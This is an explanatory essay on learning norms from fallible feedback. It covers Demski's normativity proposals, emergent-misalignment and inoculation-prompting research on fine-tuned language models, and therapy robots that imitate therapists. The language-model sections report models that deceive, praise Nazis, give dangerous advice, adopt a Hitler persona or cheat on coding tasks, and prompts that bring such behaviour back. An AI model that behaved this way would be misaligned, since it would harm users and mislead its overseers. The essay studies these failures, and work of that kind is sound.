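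In statistics, a *gold standard* is a measurement that researchers treat as the truth when judging other measurements. Demski argues that no kind of feedback should have this role in learning norms. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations can be poor, and even dictionaries contain spelling errors. As well as treating each piece of feedback as only, say, 95% reliable, the machine should be able to revise its view of what the feedback meant and to learn that a whole type of feedback is untrustworthy.

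In the clinic, a supervisor might mark each recorded lift as right or wrong, and the program could learn from her marks instead of copying the therapist. But she might mark more harshly at the end of a long day. If a colleague pointed this out, the program could give less weight to her evening marks. The colleague may be mistaken too, so the program needs some way to judge his comments, and so on. Each level of feedback can help correct the one below it, but the engineer still has to specify how the program should learn at the next level.

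Demski proposes learning at all these levels together. Lessons from one level would have to carry over to others, since nobody could teach infinitely many levels separately. For example, preferring simple explanations is a useful rule of thumb for interpreting both a lift and a supervisor's comment on it, although Demski agrees that simplicity is not enough.

He also wants people to be able to give *process-level feedback*, meaning feedback on how a machine reached its answer. For a program that learns from approval, the theory that best predicts approval may be that an action is right whenever people approve of it, even if they approve only because the program deceived them. More approval or disapproval of its actions can't refute this theory, because it predicts both. A person who could inspect the program's reasoning could reject the theory directly.

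In a follow-up post, *Normativity* (2020), Demski distinguishes a descriptive question about human values from a normative one. Facts about a person's brain or about what she would do fully answer the descriptive question. He thinks the normative question has no such final authority, because people can question any of their values and also how they revise them. He worries that many methods for learning values answer only the descriptive question, because they use a stand-in for values, such as what people say or choose.

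Demski's first attempt at a formal version used *quantilizers*, programs that choose at random from the best few options instead of always taking the best. With 100 candidate actions drawn from a source thought to be safe, a quantilizer set to 10% would pick one of the 10 that score highest. This limits the damage if the scores are wrong. In his design, quantilizers also choose the scoring rule, the safe source and the percentage for other quantilizers, until another round would make no difference. He judged that it failed two of his requirements. The design fixes the effect of each piece of feedback when it arrives, so the system cannot reinterpret that feedback later. A harmful program at the start could also pass on subtle faults to its successors and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to correct.

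### Is there one correct usage, and where do the levels end?

Jérémy, who gives only his first name, wrote a review of *Learning Normativity* that he published with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in a project modelled on academic peer review. He objects that language as a whole has no single correct usage. News reports and novels have different standards for handling facts, and what counts as believable in fiction varies between genres and readers. He accepts that a machine might surpass people at grammar, but doubts that one ideal covers creative or compelling writing. He also argues that attempts to lay down rules for language usually have a social or political aim. In *Linguistic Prescriptivism*, Barber and Stainton (2021) describe a similar view as the orthodox one, that people who prescribe correct usage are ill-informed about language and serve a bad social or political purpose.

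Shimi had earlier suggested that language seems to escape fixed rules mainly because it changes. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing today, usage statistics would still not capture its rules perfectly, and speakers would still make mistakes and know more rules than they could state. He agreed that a system that learned at every level would probably conclude that language ought to adapt.

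That reply addresses change over time but not variety between settings. Demski's argument doesn't need one standard for all language, though, because a reporter and a novelist can follow different standards and both make typing errors they would want to correct. Norms tend to depend on context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Normativity* notes that hitting someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not in daily life. The three-year-olds who let Max build after he said he wasn't playing could already make this kind of distinction. The objection is stronger against the idea of superhuman performance, which requires some agreement about what would count as better.

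Jérémy's other main objection is that the regress of levels remains unsolved. Learning what people mean by their feedback restates the problem, since no feedback is fully reliable. If a principle such as simplicity applies at every level, the machine still needs feedback on how it applies that principle. A single level that examines itself would stop the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems might never agree. He adds that a research agenda can reasonably leave its problems open.

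One reader of Demski's *Normativity* argued that a system that could revise everything would have nothing to guide its revisions. Demski replied that he did not want to remove all fixed structure. A computer's hardware is fixed but can run almost any program, and he hopes for a learner with similarly light assumptions that could come to use different ways of weighing evidence. Another reader preferred to let beliefs support one another in a circle, because human brains are finite. Demski said that the regress he described was mainly one of uncertainty rather than justification, since people can be unsure at any level without having worked out all the levels in advance. Teaching could stop once the machine was unsure about roughly the same things as its teachers.

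These answers make the regress less alarming, but the learner still depends on its starting assumptions, even if they are light. Demski has not shown that light assumptions alone would lead a learner to sensible norms. Children start with a strong expectation, which misleads them about junk from a rubbish bag. Another reader of *Learning Normativity* doubted that people can give useful feedback at high levels, because they tend to overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case.

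The example of language also only partly applies to the clinic. A word is correct largely because a community uses and accepts it, so a child who comes to agree with competent speakers has learned correct usage. But whether an early lift helps a patient recover doesn't depend on what therapists accept.

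## What standards do language models take from human text and example answers?

Unlike the clinic log, written text records judgements as well as actions. A novel calls a character cruel, a textbook explains why a treatment failed, and a customer complains about a rude waiter. A language model trained on such text therefore has evidence about norms that the arm support lacks. But the text also contains propaganda, bad advice and the speeches of villains, and the first stage of training teaches the model to predict all of it.

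### Text first, then example answers

In that first stage, *pretraining*, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word, or part of a word. The penalty is the same as in behaviour cloning. A model must continue each text as its writer would to keep the penalty low, whether the text is a nurse's leaflet or a swindler's letter. The standards it learns depend on which documents are chosen and how often each view appears in them.

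A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question about treating a burn with three more questions, as if it were continuing a list. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further on a much smaller set of requests paired with answers, in a second stage called *fine-tuning*. Whoever writes or selects the answers decides what a good answer is, much as the engineer decides which therapist to record. But the same examples can teach a model different things. A thousand polite answers about cooking could teach it about cooking, politeness or both.

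Developers of leading models now also use a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard then comes from the grader rather than from a human example. But a grader can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces, and those initially depend on what the model learned by imitation.

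### Moral judgements from predicted text

Some early evidence that text prediction yields moral judgements came from BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. Schramowski and colleagues reported in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) that BERT contained a "moral direction". A language model represents each phrase as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The moral direction orders phrases in this space from things people say one shouldn't do to things they say one should. The paper describes its findings as ethical and moral norms of society, so its claim is about what people approve of, not what is justified.

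Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned directly from people's verdicts. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data contained 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, drawn from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

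*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's method needs a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and that there is no clear way to tell whether a sample is representative. For example, Delphi said that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee. The first looks like medical advice and the second like a religious rule, but Delphi treated both as moral judgements. A different sample would have produced different verdicts. Collecting more data doesn't help, because someone first has to decide which situations to include.

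Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in the project's later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help make decisions. That is a good reason to study the judgements these systems make, but it doesn't answer the objection about where those judgements come from.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

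Delphi's makers set out to teach moral judgements. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples about one subject can change how it behaves on many others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant's code contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the results. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means harmful or deceptive in ways the developers did not want. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another language model grades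 the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble a coding task.

The effect also occurs outside code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 6,000 coding examples and wrote sets of 6,000 questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers led to misalignment on unrelated questions, but no set of correct answers did. When a user needed cash quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

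Wang and colleagues got a similar result without example answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers in one field. The model became misaligned in other fields too. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. If so, imitation of human text can shape a model's behaviour even when the model is being trained on a grader's scores.

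### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control datasets, which Dubiński and colleagues describe.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Code with a security flaw | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same coding task | Code without the flaw | No |
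| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class | The same flawed code as in the first row | No |

The educational dataset is the more informative control because it contains the same flawed code, so the code alone cannot explain the harm. Betley and colleagues proposed that an assistant that writes insecure code on request doesn't necessarily have bad intentions, but one that does so secretly probably has them. The three-year-olds who accepted Max's building once he said he wasn't playing the game also considered a stated purpose.

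What a learner infers from a flawed program can depend heavily on whether the user asked for the flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a learner starts out 99.9% sure that the assistant means well and 0.1% sure that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant leaves an unrequested flaw in 1% of its programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one program with an unrequested flaw, the probability of malice is about 5%, after two it is 71%, and after three it is 99%. If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 0.1% however many examples the learner sees. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, although it does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

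The example leaves out a third possibility, that the assistant is merely careless. Carelessness would explain writing insecure code but not praising Nazis. As with the impatient therapist, the learner's conclusion depends on its prior assumptions, which for a language model come largely from pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that the request affects training itself. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) calculated how each example would change some of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. Two examples from the same dataset often pushed the weights in similar directions, but an insecure example and an educational one often pushed them in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the answers came from the same set of flawed programs.

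Giordani concludes that the two datasets could teach opposing lessons. But he subtracted an average from the measurements before comparing them, which can exaggerate the opposition. For example, if one dataset changes two weights by (10, 1) and the other changes them by (10, −1), the changes are in almost the same direction. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. The analysis therefore shows that the request makes a difference, but not that the lessons are opposed.

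In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that stating the purpose had not removed all of the harm. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset seven times, and it again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when they placed each question inside a message about preparing class materials, which included a statement that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the message alone did not cause the increase. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the size of the effect varies between models.

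### Inoculation prompting

If a stated purpose changes what a model learns, developers can add one to the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then removed the instruction when they tested the model.

In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Each example began with an instruction that was left out during testing. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which habit the model kept.

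Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions but still wrote insecure code. The instruction had to describe what was wrong. Telling the model that the assistant's code often had subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded placebo, that users often asked for code, did not.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad answers less surprising. If a model gives a flawed program a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.1. For a choice between two options, the training step shifts the model's preference in proportion to 1 minus the probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The smaller correction puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. They add that the educational requests probably worked the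 same way.

Wichers and colleagues developed the method at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one test, the training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. A model trained with a request for brevity became almost as playful as one trained without the request, but picked up almost none of the brevity. They also found a case of over-inoculation, in which training tended to reduce a trait when the request asked for too much of it.

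Developers have used the method outside small experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since begun using it to train its Claude models.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues noticed that some prompts could make an inoculated model misaligned again. Dubiński and colleagues found that even a prompt that mentions nothing bad can do this. Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

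The researchers also tested 90 training examples in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer. The examples shared an unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained on them gave Hitler's in 31% of answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, a technique called inoculation, usually brought this rate close to zero once the instruction was removed. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the name at substantial rates. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a differently worded inoculation, only prompts very similar to it still triggered the behaviour.

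*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar problem when bad behaviour was marked, during an earlier stage of training, with an invented token whose meaning the model had to learn. Prompts that contained the token brought misalignment back, and prompts that negated it often did too, though the effect varied a lot between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when their internal representation is closer to that of the inoculation context. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

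Suppose a language model learns to advise therapists from written session notes, and the clinic adds "The waiting room is full" to the notes of every session in which a therapist hurried. The model might learn to recommend early lifts only when the waiting room is full, which is what the clinic wants. But it might also recommend them when a note says the waiting room is empty, because the wording is so similar. To add the label, someone also has to know which sessions were rushed and judge that rushing was a fault.

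Other remedies have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues instead trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. It then passed the ordinary test. When the prompt resembled a coding task, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, but that was about ten times the rate without the cue. They also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

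The inoculation experiments mostly fine-tuned models on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning may be safer because the model learns from its own answers. With the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after learning from its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, and 21.6% after learning from a different model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these differences partly explain Anthropic's better results, but they did not test reinforcement learning. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) still calls inoculation the leading defence, but notes that restoring or paraphrasing the prompt can undo it.

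### A character or a general direction?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model infers what kind of agent would give the training answers and then behaves like that agent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises a version called the *persona selection model*, in which later training refines and brings out one character. A model trained on insecure code infers that this character is malicious or sarcastic, and so behaves that way elsewhere too. The theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

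Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a program to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. They called one the "toxic persona" feature because the documents that activated it most were usually quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

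A second explanation, which doesn't involve a character, is that "give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers about code and good answers about everything else". If the training data contain only code, both rules fit equally well, and the penalty doesn't favour the narrower one. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn the broad rule more easily. They had reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad answers changed in nearly the same internal direction, with a similarity mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated.

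Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both explanations. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harm of a single answer, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions before calculating it.

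They also found that the shared direction depends on the form of the data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.28%. A single direction for harmfulness seems unlikely to produce that result.

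Li and colleagues argue against the character explanation by comparing fine-tuned models with models they had only told to be evil. The harmfulness of the models told to be evil did not consistently fall with distance from the training data. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one evil character everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a character that appears mainly in settings that resemble the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

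Distance can help predict where misalignment will appear, but it doesn't explain why flawed answers cause it. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same user requests, and the main distance measure uses only the requests, so each test question is equally far from both datasets. Yet only the insecure dataset makes a model misaligned.

The Hitler examples are better evidence that models learn a character from example answers. Naming Wagner as a favourite composer harms nobody, so a model is unlikely to learn a general rule of harmfulness from such answers. They much more plausibly point to a particular person, whose other traits the model has learned from text. But these examples were designed to identify someone, and training on insecure code may lead to wider harmful behaviour in a different way.

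Giordani offers a third explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier safety training. In his tests, the misaligned model and the original pretrained model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training cannot be the whole explanation.

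The teaching control is consistent both with the model inferring a character and with it learning a general direction. If the model infers a character, the request removes the evidence of malice. If it learns a simple rule, the request makes the flawed code expected, so there is less pressure to learn a rule about harm. The "toxic persona" found in internal measurements is itself a direction, and researchers call it a persona because of the documents that activate it, so those measurements don't settle the question either. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need training data for which the explanations predict different behaviour.

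The standard a model takes from example answers can be only loosely connected to right and wrong. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. This had some of the same effect as training on harmful code. The models became misaligned, while models trained on popular preferences did not. The researchers suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the answers even though they are harmless.

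## What does a therapy robot need to know beyond the therapist's movements?

Rehabilitation robots learn from much narrower data than language models, mostly the positions of a limb and the forces on it. A typical system records how a patient moves and how a therapist helps. A model learns to predict the help from the movement, and the robot later supplies that help without the therapist there. This would let patients practise more, often at home. It would also spare therapists some of the heavy work of supporting patients' limbs and bodies, which can injure therapists, according to Vianello, Short and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation*.

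### When to help and how hard to push

Pareek and Kesavadas (2020), in *iART*, describe a robot that learns when to help from a single session of about two minutes. The patient traces a curve on a computer screen with a stylus attached to a small robotic arm. When the therapist presses a key, the arm pulls the stylus towards the nearest point on the curve until the therapist presses a key again. Thirty times a second, the computer records the stylus's speed and distance from the curve, how sharply the curve bends, and whether the help is on. A neural network uses the last second of these measurements to estimate the probability that the therapist would be helping, and the robot helps whenever this probability is above one half. The pull always follows the same formula, so the robot doesn't learn how to help.

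Nine healthy adults played the patients, and one of the paper's authors played the therapist. The task showed three-dimensional curves on a flat screen, which made it hard enough that people needed help. After training on one curve, the network matched the therapist's choice 91.41% of the time on another. The robot then helped seven of the participants live, while the therapist pressed a key, which had no effect, to mark when they should be helped. The robot and the therapist agreed 81.85% of the time.

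That figure is less impressive than it looks because the therapist had help switched on only 24.81% of the time, so a robot that never helped would have agreed about 75% of the time. The robot helped 26.71% of the time, which was not significantly different from the therapist's total, but the two could still have helped at different times. If all three averages describe the same trials, the robot and the therapist both chose to help only 16.7% of the time, and more than a third of the robot's help came when the therapist would not have given any.

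Like the textbooks, Pareek and Kesavadas state that they assume an optimal expert. Two of their other tests show that the robot also copies a therapist who isn't optimal. In one, the therapist deliberately helped too often, stepping in at very small errors, and the robot learned to do the same. In the other, the robot learned to help whenever the participant stopped moving, even if the stylus was on the curve, because the therapist did so. This habit is close to that of the therapist who lifts a still arm after two seconds. Both tests were successes because they measured how closely the robot matched the therapist. Patients can also override the robot with a key and retrain it, but this replaces the therapist's standard with the patient's preference. A patient who enjoyed being helped could teach the robot to help more.

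Fong and Tavakoli (2018), in *Kinesthetic Teaching of a Therapist's Behavior to a Rehabilitation Robot*, wanted a robot to learn how hard to help. In kinesthetic teaching, a person programs a robot by physically moving it. Their robot records the patient and therapist doing a task together, then the patient trying it alone. At each stage of the movement, the program treats the combined force as the pull of a spring towards the goal and estimates its stiffness, K. The therapist's share is the difference:

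K(therapist) = K(with help) − K(without help)

They tested this on opening a drawer, with an able-bodied participant as the therapist and a spring as the patient. The spring could pull the drawer only part of the way. After three demonstrations with the therapist's help and three without, the robot supplied enough force to open it fully. The net force differed from the demonstrations by 1.88 newtons on average and by 8.01 at most, with a correlation of 0.40. Most of the error came near the end of the movement, where the robot pushed noticeably harder than the therapist had. The extra force didn't matter for a drawer, but with a real patient it might replace effort the patient could have made.

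The subtraction also assumes that the patient pushes equally hard with and without help. This is reasonable for a spring, but a person can push less when helped. Suppose a patient pushes with 10 newtons alone and 7 when the therapist adds 6. The total rises from 10 to 13, so the program would calculate the therapist's force as 3 newtons instead of 6. To interpret her force correctly, the robot needs to know how her help changes his effort.

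*Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training* (Loh, Crocher and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can adapt a therapist's help to versions of a task that were not in its training data. The data came from 14 physiotherapy students, who took turns as therapist and patient. The "patients" acted out three levels of impairment while reaching for a cup, moving food with a spoon and pouring water from a jug. Each task had six versions, such as a nearer or farther cup, and each pair repeated every version four times. Sensors in cuffs on the shoulder, upper arm and forearm measured the forces the therapist applied.

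Loh and colleagues trained two kinds of model on four versions of each task and tested them on the other two. One model looked up the most similar recorded moment and copied the therapist's force. The other was a statistical model of how force varied with movement. They counted a prediction as consistent with the therapist if it fell within the range of her four repetitions. Both models' predictions were consistent about 68% of the time for the versions used in training and 52–56% of the time for new ones.

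This measure allows larger errors when the therapist is less consistent. If one therapist's force ranges from 2 to 10 units and another's from 5.5 to 6.5, a prediction of 8 counts as faithful to the first therapist but not the second. The measure treats any force between a therapist's extremes as acceptable, which is a normative assumption if the robot will act on the prediction.

The students' recorded behaviour also differed from what they thought best. Because only the cuffs had sensors, they had to hold their partners there, although several would have preferred to support the elbow or wrist. Loh and colleagues used only recordings, with no robot or real patients, and acknowledge that their findings do not apply directly to a clinic.

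At least one study has involved a real patient. In *Learning Therapy Strategies from Demonstration Using Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2015), Jung, Freedman and colleagues worked with a therapist with 22 years of experience and a 73-year-old man who had had a stroke more than ten years earlier. She controlled a robot remotely and chose where it placed targets for him to reach. A program grouped the targets by whether he reached them and how long he took, then generated new sets of similar difficulty.

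Besides measuring how closely the new sets matched the therapist's past choices, Jung and colleagues showed them to her. She would have let the robot use all five sets for each of two exercises, but only one of the five for the third, because the other four had too few targets. Her approval is better evidence than a match with her past choices, since she could reject a set that resembled them. But the patient never did the new exercises, so the study does not show whether they would have helped him.

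### Why help can hold a patient back

Vianello and colleagues define motor learning as an improvement that lasts after the physical connection to the robot or partner ends. By this definition, a patient who reaches the cup with help has completed an exercise, but he has learned to reach it only if he can later do so alone.

One participant in Pareek and Kesavadas's experiments finished a task faster when the robot followed a simple rule than with a human therapist, but much of the speed came from the robot. Under the rule, the robot helped whenever the stylus strayed beyond a fixed distance from the curve. The participant stayed near that distance, where the robot kept the error small and left the participant little to do. The task took 15 seconds, and the robot helped for about half of that time. With the therapist, the same curve took a little over a minute, but help was on for only about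 a tenth of that time. This example involves one healthy person, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among patients.

A movement succeeds whenever the total force is large enough, whether it comes from the patient or the robot. Suppose that reaching a cup takes 10 units of force and a patient can manage 7 with real effort. A robot that makes up the difference supplies 3. If he eases off to 5, the robot supplies 5 and his hand still reaches the cup, so he can't tell from the result that he is doing less.

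*Assistance as needed* means giving a patient only the help he requires to perform the movement with his own effort, and reducing it as he improves. The patient in the example needs 3 units of help now and will need 2 when he can manage 8 himself. The robot has to estimate how much he could do as well as measure how much he is doing. It can do this by reducing the help slightly after each success and checking whether he makes up the difference. A robot that repeated the 3 units in its recordings would keep giving 3 even when he needed only 2.

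Too little help can also cause problems, so assistance as needed does not mean waiting as long as possible to help. Pareek and Kesavadas warn that an overly hard task can make patients anxious and lead them to stop early. Vianello and colleagues add that helping patients finish a movement can prevent frustration and keep them motivated through hundreds of repetitions.

Clinical trials give only indirect evidence about the timing of help. Loh and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 24 clinical studies in total, which found that practising everyday tasks with robots was not substantially better than practising them conventionally, even though robots can deliver more practice. They suggest that robots may fail to reproduce what therapists do. Another possibility is that practice with robots is too uniform, since only 4 of the 17 studies in one review reported varying the task. Someone who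 always reaches for a cup in the same place may get better at that movement without learning to reach for other things.

If Loh and colleagues' first explanation is right, a better copy of the therapist should improve results. But even a perfect copy would probably help no more per session than conventional therapy does, so its advantage would have to come from extra sessions. The reviews compared whole treatments and did not isolate the effect of when help began, so they are weak evidence for or against assistance as needed. The main support for it here is the reasoning about effort and learning.

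### What the two seconds contain

The engineer therefore needs to find out why the patient's arm was still when the therapist lifted it after two seconds. The right response depends on the reason, which the log doesn't record.

| Why the arm was still after two seconds | What might help |
|---|---|
| He was trying, but the arm was too weak to leave the table | Taking some of its weight, so that his own effort moves it |
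| He had not yet understood the request | Repeating it or pointing to the cup |
| He was about to start and would have moved at four seconds | Waiting |
| He had learned that she always lifts at two seconds | Waiting, after telling him that she will |

Copying her is reasonable only in the first row, and even there she may have done too much by guiding his arm all the way. Jung and colleagues' program recorded one duration for each reach, and the therapist in their study similarly suggested separating the delay due to thinking from the delay due to movement.

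Sensors that detect muscle activity could show whether the patient is trying. Pareek and Kesavadas present it as an advantage that their system doesn't need them, and for a home device it is, because the robot is cheaper and easier to set up. But without these sensors, the robot can't distinguish a patient who is straining from one who is resting. A therapist may be able to feel the difference. Vianello and colleagues note that therapists assess patients by touch, so a therapist's decision to lift may depend on something the cameras and motion sensors missed.

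Even an unaided reach can be misleading. Jung and colleagues' therapist explained that the patient found it easier to reach across his body because he could use his torso and the involuntary tightness in the muscles that bend his arm. If the exercise is meant to strengthen other movements, reaching quickly in this way may be poor practice. What a therapist does also depends on the purpose of the session. According to Vianello and colleagues, therapists may give substantial support early in rehabilitation, interfere as little as possible during an assessment, and later resist a movement to make the patient work harder.

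The case in the last row of the table is especially hard to detect, because the therapist's habit may cause the patient's stillness that seems to justify it. Her log also contains few examples of what happens when she waits. Suppose she waited in 10 of 100 such moments, and the patient then reached the cup by himself in 6 of those 10. If she had always waited, his success rate could have been lower than 60%, because she may have waited only when he looked ready to move.

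To find out, the clinic could randomly assign patients a wait of, say, 2 or 8 seconds, including only patients for whom a clinician considers both acceptable. After several weeks, it could compare how well the two groups reach without help. A larger log of the therapist's usual practice could not replace this experiment, because it would have the same gaps.

### A therapy with written rules

Some therapies specify in advance much of what an engineer can't learn from the therapist's movements. Applied behaviour analysis, for example, teaches skills by controlling what happens before and after a person's behaviour. Therapists use it widely with autistic children, though some autistic people object to its aims and methods.

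In *discrete trial training*, a common form of this therapy, each short trial follows the same sequence. The therapist gives an instruction or asks a question and gives the child a chance to respond. If the response is correct, the therapist gives praise or a reward, called *reinforcement* because it is meant to make the response more likely in future. If the child doesn't respond, the therapist gives a *prompt*, extra help such as showing the answer. If the response is wrong, the therapist corrects it and the child can try again.

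A *prompting hierarchy* arranges prompts by how much help they give. Giannetti (2024), in *Advancing Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which a small humanoid robot called NAO taught autistic children to look where someone else is looking. The robot gave up to six prompts, with seven seconds after each for the child to respond:

- For the first two, it said the child's name and "look", and turned its head towards a screen.
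- For the next two, it also pointed and said "look over there".
- The fifth added a sound from the screen, and the sixth a video.

The robot gave its prompts in *least-to-most* order, so the child always had a chance to respond with little help before the robot offered more. When the child looked at the screen, a cartoon clip played as a reward. Between the first and fourth sessions, the average prompt level at which children succeeded fell from 2.17 to 1.44. This measures the children's behaviour rather than the robot's likeness to a therapist, but it shows only that they responded sooner to this robot's prompts. They might not follow another person's gaze any better.

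For the stroke patient, a least-to-most hierarchy might be to repeat the request, point to the cup, touch his forearm, take some of the arm's weight and finally guide the whole arm. Under this hierarchy, guiding the whole arm after two seconds is a mistake, however often the therapist does it. But therapists sometimes use the opposite order, *most-to-least*, starting with full help and gradually withdrawing it so that the learner makes few errors. Guiding the whole arm could then be correct in the first week and wrong in the fourth. The robot therefore needs to know which plan the therapist is following and how far she has got.

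A written hierarchy also covers situations that are rare in recordings. As children improve, they need fewer strong prompts, so successful therapy produces few examples of what to do when a child is struggling and most needs help. A program that only copies the therapist will have the least data for those moments.

### Robots that learned the sessions

Hijaz, Korneder and Louie (2021), in *In-the-Wild Learning from Demonstration for Therapies for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, encountered this shortage in a working clinic. Eight therapists took turns controlling a humanoid robot from another room, using a virtual-reality headset and their voices. Through it, they taught four autistic children to recognise emotions from body language. The robot acted out an emotion and asked how it felt, and the therapist then praised, prompted or corrected the child.

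The researchers transcribed what the therapists said, used a program to sort it into groups, and reduced the groups to nine. These included questions, praise and a separate prompt for each of six emotions. A neural network then learned to predict the kind of remark the therapist would make next, based on the previous kind and the sound of the child's response. On examples it had not seen, it was right 43.48% of the time. It correctly predicted some of the questions and praise but none of the prompts.

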